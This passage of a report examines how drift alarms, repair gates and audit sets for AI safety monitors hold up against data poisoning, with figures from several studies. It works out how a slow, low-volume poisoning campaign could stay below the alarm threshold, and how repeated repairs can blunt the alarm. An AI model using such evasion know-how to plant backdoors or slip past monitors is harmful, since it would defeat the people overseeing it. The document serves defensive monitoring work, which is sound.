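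After an alarm, the developer labels 300 conversations from the changed traffic, retrains the probes, and tests the repair on a separate set of 300 labelled items. The repair passes if, compared with before the change, the share of harmful items caught has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked has risen by no more than 5. If it fails, the developer can label more conversations, up to 1,200 in all, before having to retrain the classifier itself.

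The study simulated 100 changes in traffic, using ten categories of harm left out of the probes' training. Seventy-nine of the repairs passed. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for the gate.

A gate of 300 items is small, however. One block contained only 47 harmful items, so each extra miss lowered the share of harmful items caught by about two points. Sandoval and Topcu put the standard error for this share at 3 to 7 points. If it is 5 points, a system that has not got worse will fail this part of the gate about 16% of the time, and one that has got 5 points worse will pass it half the time. One repaired system failed on 300 items but passed on a larger set of 2,820. A developer would need about 1,600 harmful items to reduce the standard error to one point for a monitor that catches 80% of them.

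The alarm detected the attack in all 100 runs of its own test, which covered ten attack campaigns, one for each category of harm, ten times each. In each run, the attack's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The median share at detection was 11.5%, by which point about 420 attack items had arrived. A simpler test for changes in the classifier's scores also detected every campaign, at a median share of 13.4%.

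There were false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without an attack, whereas the simpler test had none. A service with a million conversations a day would handle 19,000, the length of one run, in under half an hour, so the same settings could produce about eight false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also delay real ones.

### What would a slow, small campaign do?

The simulated campaigns consisted of new kinds of harmful traffic and were not attempts to poison the training data. They also grew quickly. An attacker who sent much less traffic over a longer time could probably avoid the alarm.

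The alarm keeps a running total of evidence that the probes are flagging more verdicts as doubtful than usual. Suppose they flag 5% of verdicts in normal traffic, and the developer sets the test to detect a rise to 7%. Each flagged verdict adds ln(0.07/0.05) = 0.336 to the total, and each of the others subtracts 0.021. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold. Additions and subtractions balance on average when the probes flag just under 6% of verdicts. If the probes flag half of the verdicts on attack conversations, an attacker whose conversations make up less than about 2% of traffic will not make the total grow steadily, however long the campaign lasts.

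On a service with a million conversations a day, 2% of traffic is 20,000 conversations. An attacker who needs 25,000 submissions to plant 250 poisoned examples could send 500 a day for 50 days, which is only 0.05% of traffic. This kind of alarm therefore does almost nothing to prevent poisoning, although it could reveal a large group of people using the resulting backdoor.

Repeated repairs can make the alarm less sensitive. After each successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu add the attack to the traffic they treat as normal. They tried five sequences of campaigns, and in two of them the last campaign raised no alarm. By then, attack material made up 54% of the "normal" traffic in one of the two. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so nobody could tell whether the last campaign had done harm. The score of each accepted repair also became the standard for the next one, so small losses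 could add up.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common methods for detecting changes in data can miss some changes entirely. A developer therefore has good reason to audit the monitor on a fixed schedule as well as after alarms, and to compare it with the first accepted release as well as the latest one.

### How clean must trusted data be?

Many defences against poisoning learn what clean data looks like from a small trusted set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how such defences for image classifiers perform when some of that set is poisoned.

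| Defence | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| Recognising backdoored networks | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC 99.9% | AUROC 62.8% |
| Removing a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack works 18.8% of the time | 62.7% |
| Removing a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack works 12.6% of the time | 81.8% |

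An audit set is less fragile than training data because the developer uses it only for scoring. One wrong label among 1,000 items changes overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. An attacker's conversation can be useful in the audit set if it is labeled correctly, because a backdoored monitor will misclassify it. Label quality matters most, so an LLM judge that shares the monitor's weaknesses should not supply the labels.

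People detect some kinds of poison much better than others. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional labellers to inspect images from 16 attacks. The labellers found about 92% of the images with changed labels, but missed more than 86% of those in which the attacker had slightly altered the picture and left the label correct. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. Text may give different results because a reader can see every word of a prompt, but an innocent-looking trigger phrase would be just as hard to recognise.

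Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, looks for a clean subset automatically. It searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned examples follow different patterns from clean ones, so they should end up in the second part. The method then selects the examples that belong most clearly to the first part. In every attack tested on CIFAR-10, it selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. On a set of road-sign photographs, selections of up to about 5% of the data stayed very clean. The method assumes that most of the data is clean.

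Later work has found other ways to do this. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) selects the most credible 1% of each class, and the selection was completely clean in 212 of 225 tests. In the other 13, it included some poisoned data, which matters because a single poisoned image did a lot of damage to the detector in the table.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares every training image with 22 verified ones, 20 clean and two poisoned, and removes the training images that most resemble the poisoned pair. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks that need no trigger, while removing at most 2% of the training set. It was less effective against backdoors, which still worked 13 to 46% of the time. To use the method, a developer would also need to have already caught two examples from the attack.

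The method wrongly removed about 200 clean images when it was given two clean examples from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the same total number of examples was chosen at random. Coverage is likely to matter at least as much for a monitor, because a trusted set with no harmless role-play could make all role-play look suspicious.

Selecting an audit set automatically can reduce its coverage. *TraceGuard* (2026) applied a poison filter to a mixture of clean image collections, and the filter removed about 6% of one collection and 41% of another. An audit set selected from user logs this way might contain no poison but also very little rare misuse, which is most important to test.

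All these methods were developed for images, and a monitor's developer usually has better options than searching a suspect log. Staff and paid testers can write conversations for known kinds of misuse, including harmful cases that are rare in traffic. Reviewers can also label a random sample of live traffic, with a cap on each account, to show how people use the service. Having two reviewers label each item separately would make errors less likely.

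### How do audit sets wear out?

An audit set becomes less reliable each time developers use it, even if they never train on it, because they learn which versions pass and adjust the next one accordingly. Later versions may then perform better on the set than on real traffic. Renggli and colleagues calculate that, at the precision described earlier, testing 32 versions takes about 63,000 labels if the developers never see the results, and 157,000 if they learn after each test whether the version passed. A team that retrains every week would reach 32 versions in just over seven months.

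One proposal is for a separate team to keep the test set and replace it after a fixed number of uses. The developers can then use the old set to help build new versions. This separation also protects against poisoning by insiders, because someone who can change the training data will not know what the test set contains.

Audit sets also need new examples as misuse changes. Piet and colleagues kept their detector current by retraining it weekly on its own labels, without new human labels. This cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But they assumed attackers would not adapt to the detector, and a poisoner could try to corrupt these automatic labels. A developer who retrains this way needs audit labels that do not come from the detector.

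The same researchers describe a system for finding new examples. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it accompanies, combines it with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the language model answers them. The system found some attacks that the retrained detector missed. It classifies a prompt mainly by how the prompt affects the model, so a misleading user report would not change the result, and staff could check the attacks it finds before adding them to the audit set.

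Developers should put new examples in dated blocks and score each block separately. Suppose the monitor's accuracy on 1,000 old examples falls from 95% to 91%, and the developer adds 1,000 new examples on which it is 99% accurate. The combined score is still 95%, which hides the decline.

A new block of examples is also weak evidence at first. Sangfor's staff can confirm a new threat with 30 real examples, but a monitor that catches all 30 could still miss up to about 10% of such conversations. The developer would need about 300 examples to lower that limit to 1%, even if the monitor caught them all, and by then attackers may have moved on to something else.
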